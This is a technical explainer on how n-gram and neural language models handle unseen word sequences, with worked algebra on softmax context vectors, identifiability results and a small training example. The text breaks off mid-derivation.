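# Why neural language models generalise to unseen n-grams: the distributional hypothesis and the geometry of context vectors

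## Next-word prediction and the word sequences it has never seen

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next word after a given stretch of text. In an example from *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a good model given "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" puts much of the probability on words such as "blue", "green" or "clear" and very little on "refrigerator". Multiplying the next-word probabilities in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence, which a speech recogniser can use to choose between two transcriptions that sound alike. Today's large language models learn language mostly through training on next-word prediction.

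A language model gets its probabilities from a finite training corpus, but it must also give sensible probabilities to the many sentences people write that no corpus contains. Neural language models do this well. Earlier models, which rely on counting, do it poorly, and the way they fail shows what a neural network has to add.

### Counting n-grams

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. "Three teams" is a bigram (n = 2) and "chases a cat" is a trigram (n = 3). An n-gram model predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it, which form the context c, and ignores everything earlier. It estimates the probability of a word w after c by counting in the corpus:

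P(w | c) = count(c w) / count(c)

An n-gram model estimates the probability of a word w after a context by dividing the number of times w comes immediately after the context by the number of times the context occurs. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with 9,332 sentences from users of a dialogue system about restaurants in Berkeley. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the estimated probability of "want" after "i" is 827/2,533, or about 0.33. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024) prove in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* that no other table of n-gram probabilities makes the training text more probable than these ratios do.

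The trouble comes from that same perfect fit. A word that never follows c in the corpus gets probability zero, and because the probabilities along a sentence multiply, a single zero wipes out the whole sentence. Cho (2015), in *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation*, a set of lecture notes from New York University, reports a search of Google Books for the phrase "I like llama". The search found nothing. A trigram model built on all those books would therefore rule out every sentence that contains the phrase, however ordinary the rest of it. (Cho admits that the phrase really needs an "a".)

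More text is of limited help because a vocabulary of V words allows V^n different n-grams. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words from a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows about 844 million bigrams and 7 × 10^17 4-grams. Jurafsky and Martin find only six continuations of "It cannot be" in all of Shakespeare.

Most possible sequences are gibberish, and it doesn't matter if a model rules them out, so a fairer measure is the share of n-grams in new, real text that the corpus lacks. *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language* (Brown, deSouza and colleagues, 1992) estimated this share from 366 million words of English. The text contained about 75 million different trigrams, 54 million of which occurred only once. A formula due to Alan Turing estimates the missing share by dividing the number of n-grams that occur only once by the length of the text, which gives 14.7 percent for trigrams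 and 2.2 percent for bigrams. About one trigram in seven in new English text would therefore be new to the model, even though each such trigram is rare.

Much larger corpora have not removed the problem. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) searched a corpus of 334 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for n-grams from human-written Reddit text and scientific papers. They chose text written after the corpus was collected, because the corpus's own held-out documents shared long passages with the training part. In the newer text, 5 percent of bigrams and 98 percent of 10-grams were absent from the corpus. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Brown and colleagues, who counted whole words and assumed that new text would resemble the old, but the share of unseen n-grams clearly grows with n. The search engine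 in *Infini-gram* (2024) extends n-gram counting to a trillion tokens and to sequences of any length, but it cannot supply counts for sequences that nobody has written.

### What back-off cannot do

Builders of n-gram models handle unseen n-grams in two standard ways. Smoothing takes a little probability away from the n-grams in the corpus and spreads it over the missing ones, most simply by adding a constant to every count. When an n-gram is missing, back-off drops the earliest word of the context and uses the estimate for the shorter sequence. Interpolation, a related method, always mixes the estimates for long and short sequences.

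Adding a constant is a crude method. In the restaurant corpus, adding one to every bigram count cuts the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26, because so much probability goes to pairs that never occur. Back-off and interpolation work far better, since the shorter sequence carries some information about the longer one. But both have a limit that no choice of weights removes, which Cho illustrates with an example about a llama.

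Suppose the corpus contains "chases a cat", "chases a dog" and "chases a rabbit", but not "chases a llama". A human reader notices that animals tend to follow "chases a" and readily accepts "llama". A back-off model drops "chases" and uses the frequency of "llama" after "a", which has nothing to do with chasing. If "a theorem" is more common in the corpus than "a llama", the model will give "chases a theorem" a higher probability than "chases a llama". The model cannot apply the three trigrams it has seen to a fourth animal, because each word is a separate entry in its tables.

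Cho rejects the idea of giving the model a dictionary, which would list the llama as an animal, because using a definition already requires understanding language, and because dictionaries are limited and slow to change. The model would do better to learn from the text itself which words are alike. Some counting models do this, including one by Brown and colleagues that sorts words into classes by their neighbours, and neural language models do it with vectors.

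### The feed-forward neural language model

Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent presented the model in 2000, and *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) gave the full account. In the paper's example, a model trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should assign almost as high a probability to "A dog was running in a room", because "dog" and "cat" play much the same role, as do "room" and "bedroom" and the other corresponding words.

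Like an n-gram model, the neural model predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words, but it calculates the probability of each word instead of estimating it from a table of counts.

The calculation begins with the input embeddings. Every word v in the vocabulary has a learned vector e_v of m numbers, which represents the word at every position in the context. Bengio and colleagues set m to 30, 60 or 100 for vocabularies of many thousands of words. The vectors can start out random, in which case "dog" is at first no closer to "cat" than to "theorem", and any similarity between "dog" and "cat" has to come from training.

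The model then lays the input embeddings of the n − 1 context words end to end. This concatenation gives one long vector x(c), in which each position has its own stretch, so the order of the words is not lost. A hidden layer turns it into the context vector h(c):

h(c) = tanh(H x(c) + d)

Here H is a learned matrix, d is a learned vector, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The encoder is the part of the model that computes h(c) from the context words. Cho also calls x(c) a "context vector", but the name suits h(c) better because the next step receives only h(c).

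For that step every word w has a second learned vector, the output vector u_w, which stands for the word when it is a candidate for the next position. It has as many components as h(c). The score of w after c, its logit, is the inner product u_w · h(c): multiply the two vectors component by component and add up the results. For vectors of a given length, the logit is highest when the two point in the same direction. Finally the softmax function turns the logits of all the words into probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

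P(w | c) = exp(u_w · h(c)) / Z(c), where Z(c) = Σ_v exp(u_v · h(c))

The sum Z(c) runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to one.

The original model also adds to each logit a learned bias b_w that does not depend on the context. Cho omits it without changing what the model can express, because appending b_w to the output vector and a constant 1 to every context vector gives exactly the same probabilities. Bengio and colleagues also allowed optional direct connections from x(c) to the logits, which the formulas above leave out.

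An exponential is never zero, so this model never rules a word out entirely, but adding a constant to every count has the same effect. To generalise well, the model must also give "llama" more probability than "theorem" after "chases a", and whether it does depends on where training puts the vectors. Training goes through the corpus word by word, each time slightly adjusting the input embeddings, output vectors and hidden layer together so that the word that came next becomes more probable.

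The model is also much smaller than a full table of probabilities. With a vocabulary of 16,383 words, five words of context, 30 numbers per input embedding and 40 components in h(c), all sizes that Bengio and colleagues used in 2000, a model without direct connections has about 1.2 million adjustable numbers. A table with one entry for every combination of context and next word would need about 2 × 10^25. Each table entry can change without affecting any other context, but in the network every context passes through the same matrix H and takes its word vectors from the same set, so an adjustment that improves the prediction after one context alters the predictions after many others. Bengio and colleagues rely on this to spread what the model learns from one sentence to similar sentences, though sharing alone doesn't guarantee that the other predictions improve.

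Modern language models are mostly transformers, which have a much more elaborate encoder than the 2003 model. It can process thousands of tokens and use the earlier ones when representing each token. The output layer has hardly changed. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) observes that current architectures differ widely in their hidden layers but share an output layer made of a single linear mapping and a softmax, and *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gives the same formula as above in different notation. Conclusions that follow from the output layer alone therefore apply to transformers as well as to the 2003 model, but conclusions about the encoder do not transfer as easily.

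### A new next word, or a new context

An n-gram can be missing from the corpus in two different ways, and they call for different explanations.

Sometimes the context is familiar and only the next word is new. Cho's example uses a training corpus of three sentences, which contain the phrases "three teams", "four teams" and "four groups". The bigram "three groups" does not occur, but "three" occurs once as a context, so the counting formula gives 0/1, or zero. During training, the neural model has predicted a word from h(three) and adjusted its vectors accordingly. Training on "three teams" alone does not explain why h(three) should also give a good score to "groups", which never followed "three".

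The model can also generalise to "chases a llama", but whereas it can use the similar context "four" to make predictions after "three", for "llama" it has to rely on similar next words such as "cat" and "dog". This works only if "llama" appears elsewhere in the corpus after contexts that "cat" or "dog" also follow. Otherwise, training does not push the output vector of "llama" towards theirs.

In other cases the context itself is new. Suppose the corpus has the sentence about the cat in the bedroom but nowhere the words "A dog was running in a". To predict the next word from all six words, the counting formula would have to divide zero by zero; as Cotterell and colleagues note, it holds only where the denominator is positive. The neural model still produces a context vector, since its encoder accepts any combination of words in the vocabulary. Because this context has no followers in the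 training text, the position of its vector depends on the words in the context and on what the encoder learned from other contexts. Bengio and colleagues remarked in 2000 that a model that instead had a separate vector for each context could store a great deal, much as n-gram tables do, but would not naturally generalise across the many ways of using a word.

How often each case arises depends on the length of the context. A bigram model conditions on one word, and nearly every word has occurred in its training data, so almost all its unseen n-grams are of the "three groups" sort. Longer contexts are less likely to have occurred before. Merrill and colleagues measured, at each point in their new human-written text, the longest run of tokens ending there that also appeared in the 334-billion-token corpus. The average was 4.74 tokens, so a transformer that conditions on hundreds of tokens almost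 always predicts from a context that is new as a whole. An account that covered only the "three groups" case would leave out most of its predictions.

In Cho's explanation of how neural models generalise, the softmax gives the same next word similar probabilities in two contexts only if their context vectors lie close together, so training has to place contexts that share next words near each other. What the model learned about the words that follow "four", such as "groups", then carries over to "three". Cho sees this as a demonstration of the distributional hypothesis, the claim from linguistics that words which occur in similar contexts have similar meanings.

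## Why equal softmax outputs force equal context vectors

Cho supports this explanation with a few lines of algebra about the softmax, but the algebra has two gaps and the conclusion as stated is false. A corrected version holds exactly when two contexts have equal next-word distributions, provided that the output vectors meet a certain condition. When the distributions are only nearly equal, the result depends heavily on how one measures the difference between them.

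### One word after two contexts

Cho starts with two contexts, j and k, that have similar next-word distributions because similar sets of words follow them. Their context vectors are h_j and h_k, and the sums in their softmax denominators are Z_j and Z_k. Cho then picks out a single word w and sets the biases aside. Dividing the softmax probability of w after j by its probability after k gives

P(w | j) / P(w | k) = (Z_k / Z_j) exp(u_w · (h_j − h_k))

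If w is equally probable after both contexts, this ratio is 1. According to Cho, the inner product u_w · (h_j − h_k) must then be zero, and unless u_w is all zeros, the way to make it zero is to bring h_j and h_k together. Cho concludes that contexts with a shared next word must lie near each other, because if they were far apart, the probabilities of that word would differ substantially and the model would be bad.

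Cho begins with contexts whose whole distributions are similar but ends with the weaker premise that contexts merely share one follower. The algebra doesn't work even from the stronger premise.

The trouble starts with the factor Z_k / Z_j. The two sums usually differ, so a ratio of 1 requires

u_w · (h_j − h_k) = log(Z_j / Z_k)

and the right-hand side is zero only if the sums happen to be equal. Take a vocabulary of two words with output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the context vector is (0, 0), both logits are 0, the sum is 2 and each word has probability 1/2. If the context vector is (1, 1), both logits are 1, the sum is 2e and each word still has probability 1/2. The probabilities are identical, yet the inner product that Cho sets to zero is 1. An inner product of zero doesn't guarantee equal probabilities either. Moving the context vector from (0, 0) to (0, 1) leaves the logit of the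 first word unchanged, but its probability drops from 0.5 to 0.27 because the logit of the other word has gone up.

Even if the sums are equal and the inner product is zero, the context vectors can be far apart. A zero inner product means only that h_j − h_k is perpendicular to u_w, so in a 40-dimensional space the two vectors can differ by any amount in the other 39 dimensions.

A larger vocabulary does not guarantee that equal softmax outputs come from equal context vectors. For example, a vocabulary of three words could have the output vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0). The context vectors (1, 0) and (1, 10) are 10 apart, but both give logits of 1, −1 and 0, and therefore probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The second component of every output vector is zero, so the second component of the context vector does not affect the predictions. This contradicts Cho's claim that contexts far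 apart get very different probabilities.

Adding a fourth word with output vector (0, 1) means the model can no longer make the same predictions from the contexts at (1, 0) and (1, 10). The new word's logit is 0 in the first context and 10 in the second, so its probability is 0.20 in the first and 0.9998 in the second.

### Comparing two words after the same context

To repair the argument, one compares two words after the same context before comparing contexts. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, use this step in a proof about pairs of models, and it works just as well for pairs of contexts. The log-odds of a word w against a word v after context c are

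log [P(w | c) / P(v | c)] = (u_w − u_v) · h(c) + b_w − b_v

Both probabilities have the same denominator Z(c), so it cancels. The biases b_w and b_v are still there, but they don't depend on the context. Subtracting the log-odds after k from the log-odds after j removes them too, and leaves

(u_w − u_v) · (h_j − h_k)

If the two contexts have equal next-word distributions, this quantity is zero for every pair of words, so h_j − h_k is perpendicular to every difference between two output vectors. Suppose these differences span the space, meaning every vector in the space is a weighted sum of them. Only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so h_j = h_k.

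This proves what Cho set out to show, for exactly equal distributions and under the spanning condition, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. If the context vector has d components, meeting the condition takes at least d + 1 words, because d + 1 words give d differences from a common reference word. Language models have far more words than that. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and context vectors with on the order of thousands of components. Roeder and colleagues add that output vectors drawn at random meet the condition with probability one.

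The condition must concern the differences between output vectors, not the vectors themselves. In the two-word example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the plane, but their only difference, up to sign, is (1, −1). The context vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1) differ in a direction perpendicular to that difference, so the model makes the same predictions from both. Adding the same vector to every output vector also leaves the predictions unchanged, because it shifts all the logits after a given context by the same amount.

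Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, work out what still holds when the condition fails. Any context vector is the sum of a part in the space spanned by the output-vector differences and a part perpendicular to that space. The perpendicular part has no effect on the predictions, so two contexts with equal distributions can differ in it by any amount, but they must agree in the first part. The paper calls the number of dimensions that affect the predictions the model's effective complexity. In the three-word example it is one, although the vectors have two components.

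### When the predictions are only nearly equal

Two contexts in a trained model almost never have exactly equal distributions, so the result is useful in practice only if nearly equal distributions also imply nearly equal context vectors.

Choose a reference word v and write ℓ(c) for the list of the log-odds of all the other words against v after context c. Let D be the matrix that has one row u_w − u_v for each of those words. The equations of the last section, stacked on top of each other, become

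ℓ(j) − ℓ(k) = D (h_j − h_k)

The smallest singular value of D, written σ_min, is the smallest factor by which D stretches any vector. It is above zero exactly when the differences span the space. The right-hand side is therefore at least σ_min times as long as h_j − h_k, and so

‖h_j − h_k‖ ≤ ‖ℓ(j) − ℓ(k)‖ / σ_min

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Small differences in log-odds mean a small distance between the context vectors, unless σ_min is small too.

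In the four-word example, with (0, 0) as the reference, σ_min is 1. If the log-odds of the three other words each differ by at most 0.1 between two contexts, the context vectors are at most 0.17 apart. If the fourth word has the output vector (0, 0.01) instead of (0, 1), the output-vector differences still span the plane, so equal predictions still force equal context vectors, but σ_min is only 0.01. The context vectors (1, 0) and (1, 10) then give the fourth word probabilities of 0.197 and 0.213. Its log-odds differ by 0.1 and the other log-odds don't differ at all, so the bound on the distance is 0.1/0.01 = 10, which equals the actual distance between the two vectors.

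The distance of 10 between the two contexts depends on the units. If we multiply the second component of every output vector by 100 and divide the second component of every context vector by 100, all the logits stay the same, but the two contexts are only 0.1 apart. This kind of rescaling keeps equal context vectors equal but can change the distance between unequal ones. Cho's statement that context vectors must be similar "in terms of Euclidean distance" therefore has a definite meaning only relative to the size of the output vectors in each direction.

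### From close vectors to close predictions

The argument so far has gone from predictions to context vectors. Generalisation needs the converse, that if the model has given two contexts nearby vectors, its predictions after them must be similar, including for words that have followed only one of the two.

This implication is easier to prove and doesn't require the spanning condition. Let U be the length of the longest output vector and r the distance between h_j and h_k. For any word w,

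log P(w | j) − log P(w | k) = u_w · (h_j − h_k) − log(Z_j / Z_k)

An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so the first term on the right lies between −Ur and Ur. The same holds for the logit of every other word in the vocabulary: going from k to j changes it by at most Ur. Each exponential in the sum Z therefore changes by a factor between exp(−Ur) and exp(Ur), and so does the sum as a whole, which puts log(Z_j / Z_k) between −Ur and Ur as well. Together,

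|log P(w | j) − log P(w | k)| ≤ 2Ur

Biases make no difference here, because each of them multiplies the same term of the sum in both contexts.

Suppose the longest output vector has length 2 and the context vectors of "three" and "four" are 0.1 apart. Then the log-probability of any next word differs by at most 0.4 between the two contexts, so its probability differs by a factor of at most about 1.5. If the model gives "groups" a probability of 0.5 after "four", it must give "groups" a probability of at least 0.33 after "three", even if "three groups" never occurred in the training text.

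Cho's explanation relies on both implications. The first step infers close vectors from similar predictions: a good model has to put contexts with similar continuations close together. This requires the spanning condition and log-odds that nearly agree. The second step infers similar predictions from close vectors: the model gives "groups" nearly the same probability after "three" as it learned to give it after "four". This requires only that the two context vectors be close, relative to the length of the output vectors.

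Combining the two can easily make the argument circular. If we assume that two contexts have the same distribution over the whole vocabulary, we have already assumed that they agree about "groups", and we have inferred nothing about one context from the other. The argument explains generalisation only if agreement about some words determines the probabilities of others.

Proving that two context vectors are equal requires only d + 1 words whose output-vector differences span the space, where d is the number of components in a context vector. If two contexts give the same log-odds among those words, their context vectors are equal, so they also give the same predictions for all the remaining words. Because the vocabulary is much larger than d, a small fraction of the words can determine the rest. In a model with the sizes that Bengio and colleagues used in 2000, 40 components and 16,383 words,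 agreement on 41 suitable words would fix the predictions for the other 16,342. In a table of counts, two contexts could agree on those 41 words and still differ on the others.

Cho's contexts "three" and "four" share only one following word, "teams", which is far short of 41, so the algebra of the softmax does not by itself place them next to each other.

### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

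The bound on the distance between context vectors uses log-odds, but training does not compare log-odds. It lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log P for the words that actually came next. Apart from a constant, this loss equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model's distributions from those in the data, averaged over contexts. The KL divergence between two distributions p and q is

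KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_w p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

The KL divergence D(p‖q) is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. Since it multiplies each log-ratio by p(w), a word with a tiny probability under p hardly affects it.

Two context vectors can be far apart even when the distributions they produce are almost the same by KL divergence, the measure that training uses. Suppose "theorem" has a probability of 10^−6 after one context and 10^−9 after another, and the other words keep the same relative probabilities. The KL divergence between the two distributions is only about 0.000006, but the log-odds of "theorem" against any other word differ by 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. If the output vectors of "theorem" and some other word are 1 apart, the two context vectors must therefore be at least 6.9 apart.

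Most words are like this. Nielsen and colleagues observe that often only a few next tokens are plausible, and the rest of the vocabulary has probabilities near zero. The training text also contains very little evidence about these words. Telling a probability of 10^−6 from one of 10^−9 by counting would require millions of occurrences of the same context.

Even when the spanning condition holds comfortably, a small KL divergence between two next-word distributions doesn't show that the context vectors are close. Suppose four words have the output vectors (20, 0), (−20, 0), (0, 20) and (0, −20), and two contexts have the vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). The word with output vector (20, 0) gets a probability of about 0.99995 after both contexts. The KL divergence between the distributions is only about 0.0009, although the log-odds between the words at (0, 20) and (0, −20) are 20 after one context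 and −20 after the other. Doubling the length of all the output vectors reduces the KL divergence to about 0.00000008, while the context vectors stay 1 apart.

So a model can predict the same word with near certainty after two contexts whose vectors are far apart. Cho's "must" is too strong for distributions that are similar in this sense.

### Different models with nearly the same predictions

The main theorem of Nielsen and colleagues (2025) addresses the related question of whether two separately trained models that make nearly the same predictions have similar context vectors. This question is part of the study of identifiability, the extent to which a model's predictions determine its internals.

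A model's predictions do not determine its context vectors completely. Multiplying every context vector by an invertible matrix A and every output vector by the transpose of A's inverse leaves each inner product, and so every prediction, unchanged. The linear identifiability theorem, which Nielsen and colleagues take from Roeder and colleagues and others, shows that the context vectors can differ only by such a matrix. If two models whose vectors have the same number of components give the same distribution after every context, and one of them meets the spanning condition, then there is a single invertible matrix A such that h(c) = A h′(c) for every context c.

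The proof is the log-odds argument again. Let L be a matrix whose columns are the output-vector differences for d pairs of words, chosen so that these differences span the space in one model. Let L′ be the matrix for the same pairs in the other model. Equal log-odds mean that Lᵀh(c) = L′ᵀh′(c), where ᵀ marks the transpose. Multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ gives the linear relation h(c) = Ah′(c), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. For two contexts in a single model, L and L′ are the same matrix, so A is the identity and h_j = h_k.

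The theorem requires exact equality, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that it does not extend to models that are merely close in KL divergence. They construct pairs of models. In one model, all output vectors have the same length ρ, and each context vector is closer in direction to one of them than to any other, so the contexts form a cluster around the direction of each output vector. The other model has the same output vectors but assigns some of them to different words, and each cluster moves with its word. Every context vector keeps its length and its angle to the output vector of its most probable word. Two neighbouring clusters in one model can therefore be on opposite sides of the space in the other, and no linear transformation can separate neighbouring clusters in this way.

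As ρ grows, the probability of the most likely word after each context approaches 1 in both models, and the KL divergence between the models goes to zero, but the context vectors do not change. In a numerical version with two components, raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of vectors are linear transformations of each other, never rose above 0.001.

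Nielsen and colleagues show that if each input in the training data has only one correct label, two models can both get arbitrarily close to zero loss while their representations are far from linearly related. In language, this condition holds for contexts that occur only once in the training text, as most long ones do. When the same context occurs with several different next words, the loss cannot reach zero, and the model has to match the proportions of those words to minimise it.

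These results compare two models, not two contexts in one model. All contexts in a model share the same output vectors, so these vectors can't change from one context to the next. Both cases still have the same cause, which the four-word example shows on a small scale. The KL divergence barely constrains the log-odds of improbable words, but the position of a context vector depends on them.

To get a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues replace the KL divergence with their own log-likelihood variance distance. For each word, it takes the log-probabilities in both models, scales them by how much the word's log-odds against a reference word vary across inputs, and measures how much the gap between the models varies. A matching calculation, with words and inputs swapped, covers the output vectors. Because the distance does not weight words by their probability, a very rare word can count as much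 as a common one. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the two models' representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2dε, where d is the number of components. This guarantee is weak for large models. With 1,000 components, the bound is below 1 only if ε is below 0.0005, and ε has to hold for every word but one.

Nielsen and colleagues experimented with images rather than text. They trained ten classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They changed only the random seed between models and used two-dimensional representations so that they could plot them. "Automobile" and "truck" were neighbours in all ten models, as were "cat" and "dog", but "airplane" and "bird" were neighbours in only five. In one model, "truck" lay between "automobile" and "ship", while in another it lay between "automobile" and "horse". These two models had almost the same test loss,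 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55.

That pair shows that models can perform equally well with differently arranged representations. The KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, which is too large for the pair to be an instance of the theorem. Having only two components also restricts how the representations can be arranged, because each of ten clusters around a circle can have only two neighbours. In further experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar distributions, as measured by the new distance, and more similar representations. The theorem proves that dissimilar solutions exist, and these experiments suggest that larger networks are less likely to learn them.

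In a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) use a simpler measure. They shift the output vectors so that they sum to zero, then take the root-mean-square difference between the two models' logits. The dissimilarity between the models' representations is at most a constant times this logit distance, divided by the smallest singular value that any choice of output-vector differences produces. This bound has the same form as the one for two contexts.

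The follow-up also gives a condition under which a small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance. If every probability in both models is at least τ, the square of the logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ cannot be more than 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. Guaranteeing a logit distance below 1 would therefore require a KL divergence below about 0.00000004. The same inequality applies to two contexts in one model, because they can be treated as two models with the same output vectors and a single input.

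Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference in distillation, which trains a "student" model to reproduce the predictions of a "teacher". On synthetic pictures of birds, students that minimised the KL divergence classified 93 percent correctly, and students that minimised a logit distance classified 92 percent correctly. The mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.42 for the KL students and 0.99 for the logit students. A linear classifier could read attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's representations with 92 percent accuracy. Its accuracy was 72 to 75 percent on the logit students' representations and only 6 percent on the KL students', compared with 3 percent for guessing.

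The logit-trained students also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise that divergence, which complicates the comparison. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how well each kind of training worked rather than what a small KL divergence allows. Nielsen and colleagues leave experiments on language models to future work. They also note that other researchers have found linearly similar representations in models trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and suggest that the early phases of training may contribute to the similarity.

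## How training pulls contexts together: a three-phrase example

If the context vectors for "three" and "four" end up close together, training must have moved them there, because the softmax alone does not. Cho's corpus of three phrases is small enough to work out these movements by hand. Training first brings the two contexts together, but separates them again if it continues without limits.

### How one training step moves the vectors

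Suppose the word y comes next after the context c in the training text. By the softmax formula, the loss for this prediction is

−log P(y | c) = −u_y · h(c) + log Z(c)

Gradient descent moves each vector a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A small increase in the logit of a word w raises log Z(c) by P(w | c) times that increase. If w is y, the increase also lowers the first term by the full amount. The slope of the loss is therefore P(y | c) − 1 for the logit of y and P(w | c) for the logit of any other word. Each logit is the inner product u_w · h(c), so the chain rule gives these directions of movement:

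- h(c) moves along u_y − Σ_v P(v | c) u_v
- u_y moves along (1 − P(y | c)) h(c)
- u_w, for every other word w, moves along −P(w | c) h(c)

The context vector moves towards the output vector of the word that came next and away from the average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The output vector of the next word moves towards the context vector, and all the other output vectors move away from it.

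If "teams" follows both "three" and "four", both context vectors gain a multiple of the same vector, u_teams. If "teams" and "groups" both follow "four", both output vectors gain a multiple of h(four). Contexts that share a follower therefore move closer together, as do followers that share a context. If the random initial vectors are short, the shared part soon dominates them, but if they are long, their initial differences can survive.

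The optimiser can also make word vectors similar for reasons unrelated to shared contexts. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) points out that in each step of plain gradient descent, the movements of the output vectors add up to zero, so their average stays the same. Most language models instead use Adam, which takes relatively larger steps for rare words and makes the output vectors drift together in one direction. This shared shift doesn't change the output layer's predictions, but it makes all words look alike, judged by the angles between their vectors. In a model with 125 million parameters, the similarities between word vectors had a correlation of only 0.05 with human ratings of word similarity. Giving all words the same step scale raised the correlation to 0.57.

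Many models also use the same vector for a word's input embedding and output vector. *Stop Jostling* (2026) lists three separate pulls on such a vector, which occur when the word is part of the context, when it is the correct next word, and when it is any other candidate. The calculations below leave this complication out. They also let each context vector move freely instead of passing the changes through an encoder, a simplification called the unconstrained features model.

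### What Cho claims for "three groups"

Cho argues that a model trained only on "three teams", "four teams" and "four groups" should place "three" close to "four". Since "groups" is as likely as "teams" after "four", the model will then "have to" give "groups" a high probability after "three" as well.

But "teams" follows "three" every time and "four" only half the time. Let "other" stand for a third word in the vocabulary that follows neither number. The proportions of "teams", "groups" and "other" in the corpus are (1, 0, 0) after "three" and (1/2, 1/2, 0) after "four". A model that fits the corpus perfectly gives "three groups" a probability of zero, just as the counting formula does.

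The softmax can give a word a probability as close to zero as we like. Cho gives no numbers for this example, so the calculations here and below are this report's own. With logits of (6.67, −3.33, −3.33) after "three" and (3.33, 3.33, −6.67) after "four", the probabilities match the corpus to within 0.0001. "Groups" then has a probability of 0.00005 after "three", exactly the same as "other". Two-component context vectors are enough to produce these logits.

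If the model put "three" and "four" at the same point instead, it would have to use one distribution for both. The best choice is (2/3, 1/3, 0), which gives an average loss of 0.637 per phrase. Separate distributions can lower the loss to 0.462. Minimising the loss therefore requires keeping the two contexts apart, the opposite of what Cho concludes.

### Two components of the first step

What training does on the way to the minimum is another matter. If all logits start at zero, every word has a probability of 1/3. Each training phrase then pushes the logit of its second word up by 2/3 and the logits of the other two words down by 1/3. "Three teams" contributes (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) to the column for "three". The two phrases with "four" add up to (1/3, 1/3, −2/3). Because the loss is an average over three phrases, the first descent direction for the logits is one third of this matrix:

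| | three | four |
|---|---|---|
| teams | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| groups | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| other | −1/3 | −2/3 |

In the column for "three", "groups" and "other" are tied. The preference for "groups" appears only when we break the matrix into simpler parts.

The singular value decomposition does this for any matrix. It writes the matrix as a sum of components, each with a list of row weights, a list of column weights, and a positive number called the singular value, which measures the component's size. Each entry of a component is the product of its row's weight, its column's weight and the singular value. Each list has length 1 as a vector. The row lists of different components are perpendicular to each other, and so are the column lists. The component with the largest singular value is the best approximation to the matrix, in squared error, that any single component can give.

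This example has two components, with singular values of 1 and 0.577. The larger one gives "three" and "four" equal weights, so it contains what the two columns have in common. The smaller one gives them opposite weights, so it contains the difference between the columns.

| | three: teams, groups, other | four: teams, groups, other |
|---|---|---|
| Larger component | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
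| Smaller component | 0.167, −0.333, 0.167 | −0.167, 0.333, −0.167 |
| Sum | 0.667, −0.333, −0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, −0.667 |

A model that has learned only the larger component treats the two contexts as identical and gives "groups" a higher probability than "other" after "three". Doubling this component and applying the softmax gives probabilities of 0.67 for "teams", 0.24 for "groups" and 0.09 for "other". Adding the smaller component in full removes the advantage of "groups".

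With so few phrases, this is no better than back-off, which would also rank "groups" above "other" after "three" because only "groups" occurs in the corpus as a second word. Adding "drink water", "sip water" and "sip milk" separates the two explanations. "Water" now occurs twice as a second word and "groups" only once, so backing off to word frequencies ranks "three water" above "three groups". The same calculation with all six phrases and four candidate words gives singular values of 1.62, 0.71 and 0.62. In the full matrix, "groups", "milk" and "water" are tied after "three", but the largest component alone gives 0.36 for "teams", 0.22 for "groups", −0.22 for "milk" and −0.36 for "water". This component separates things one counts from things one drinks, though the data doesn't label them, and "groups" scores higher than the drinks because it is on the same side as "teams".

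### Why the larger component comes first

If the model had the same softmax and loss but a separate adjustable logit for every pair of context and word, it would never learn the larger component first. The column for "three" would depend only on "three teams", which affects "groups" and "other" equally, so those two words would stay tied throughout training.

In a neural model, each logit is a product of two learned vectors. The gradients above show that context vectors grow at a rate proportional to the output vectors, and vice versa. Each component of the logits therefore grows exponentially at first, at a rate proportional to its singular value. By the time the larger component has grown 1,000-fold, the smaller one has grown only about 54-fold (1,000 to the power 0.577).

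Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the whole course of learning for a related network. It multiplies its input by one weight matrix and the result by another, without a tanh or a softmax, and training minimises the squared error. If the inputs are perpendicular to each other and the weights start out small and suitably aligned, each component develops independently. Its strength a starts near zero and approaches its singular value s according to

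da/dt = 2a(s − a)

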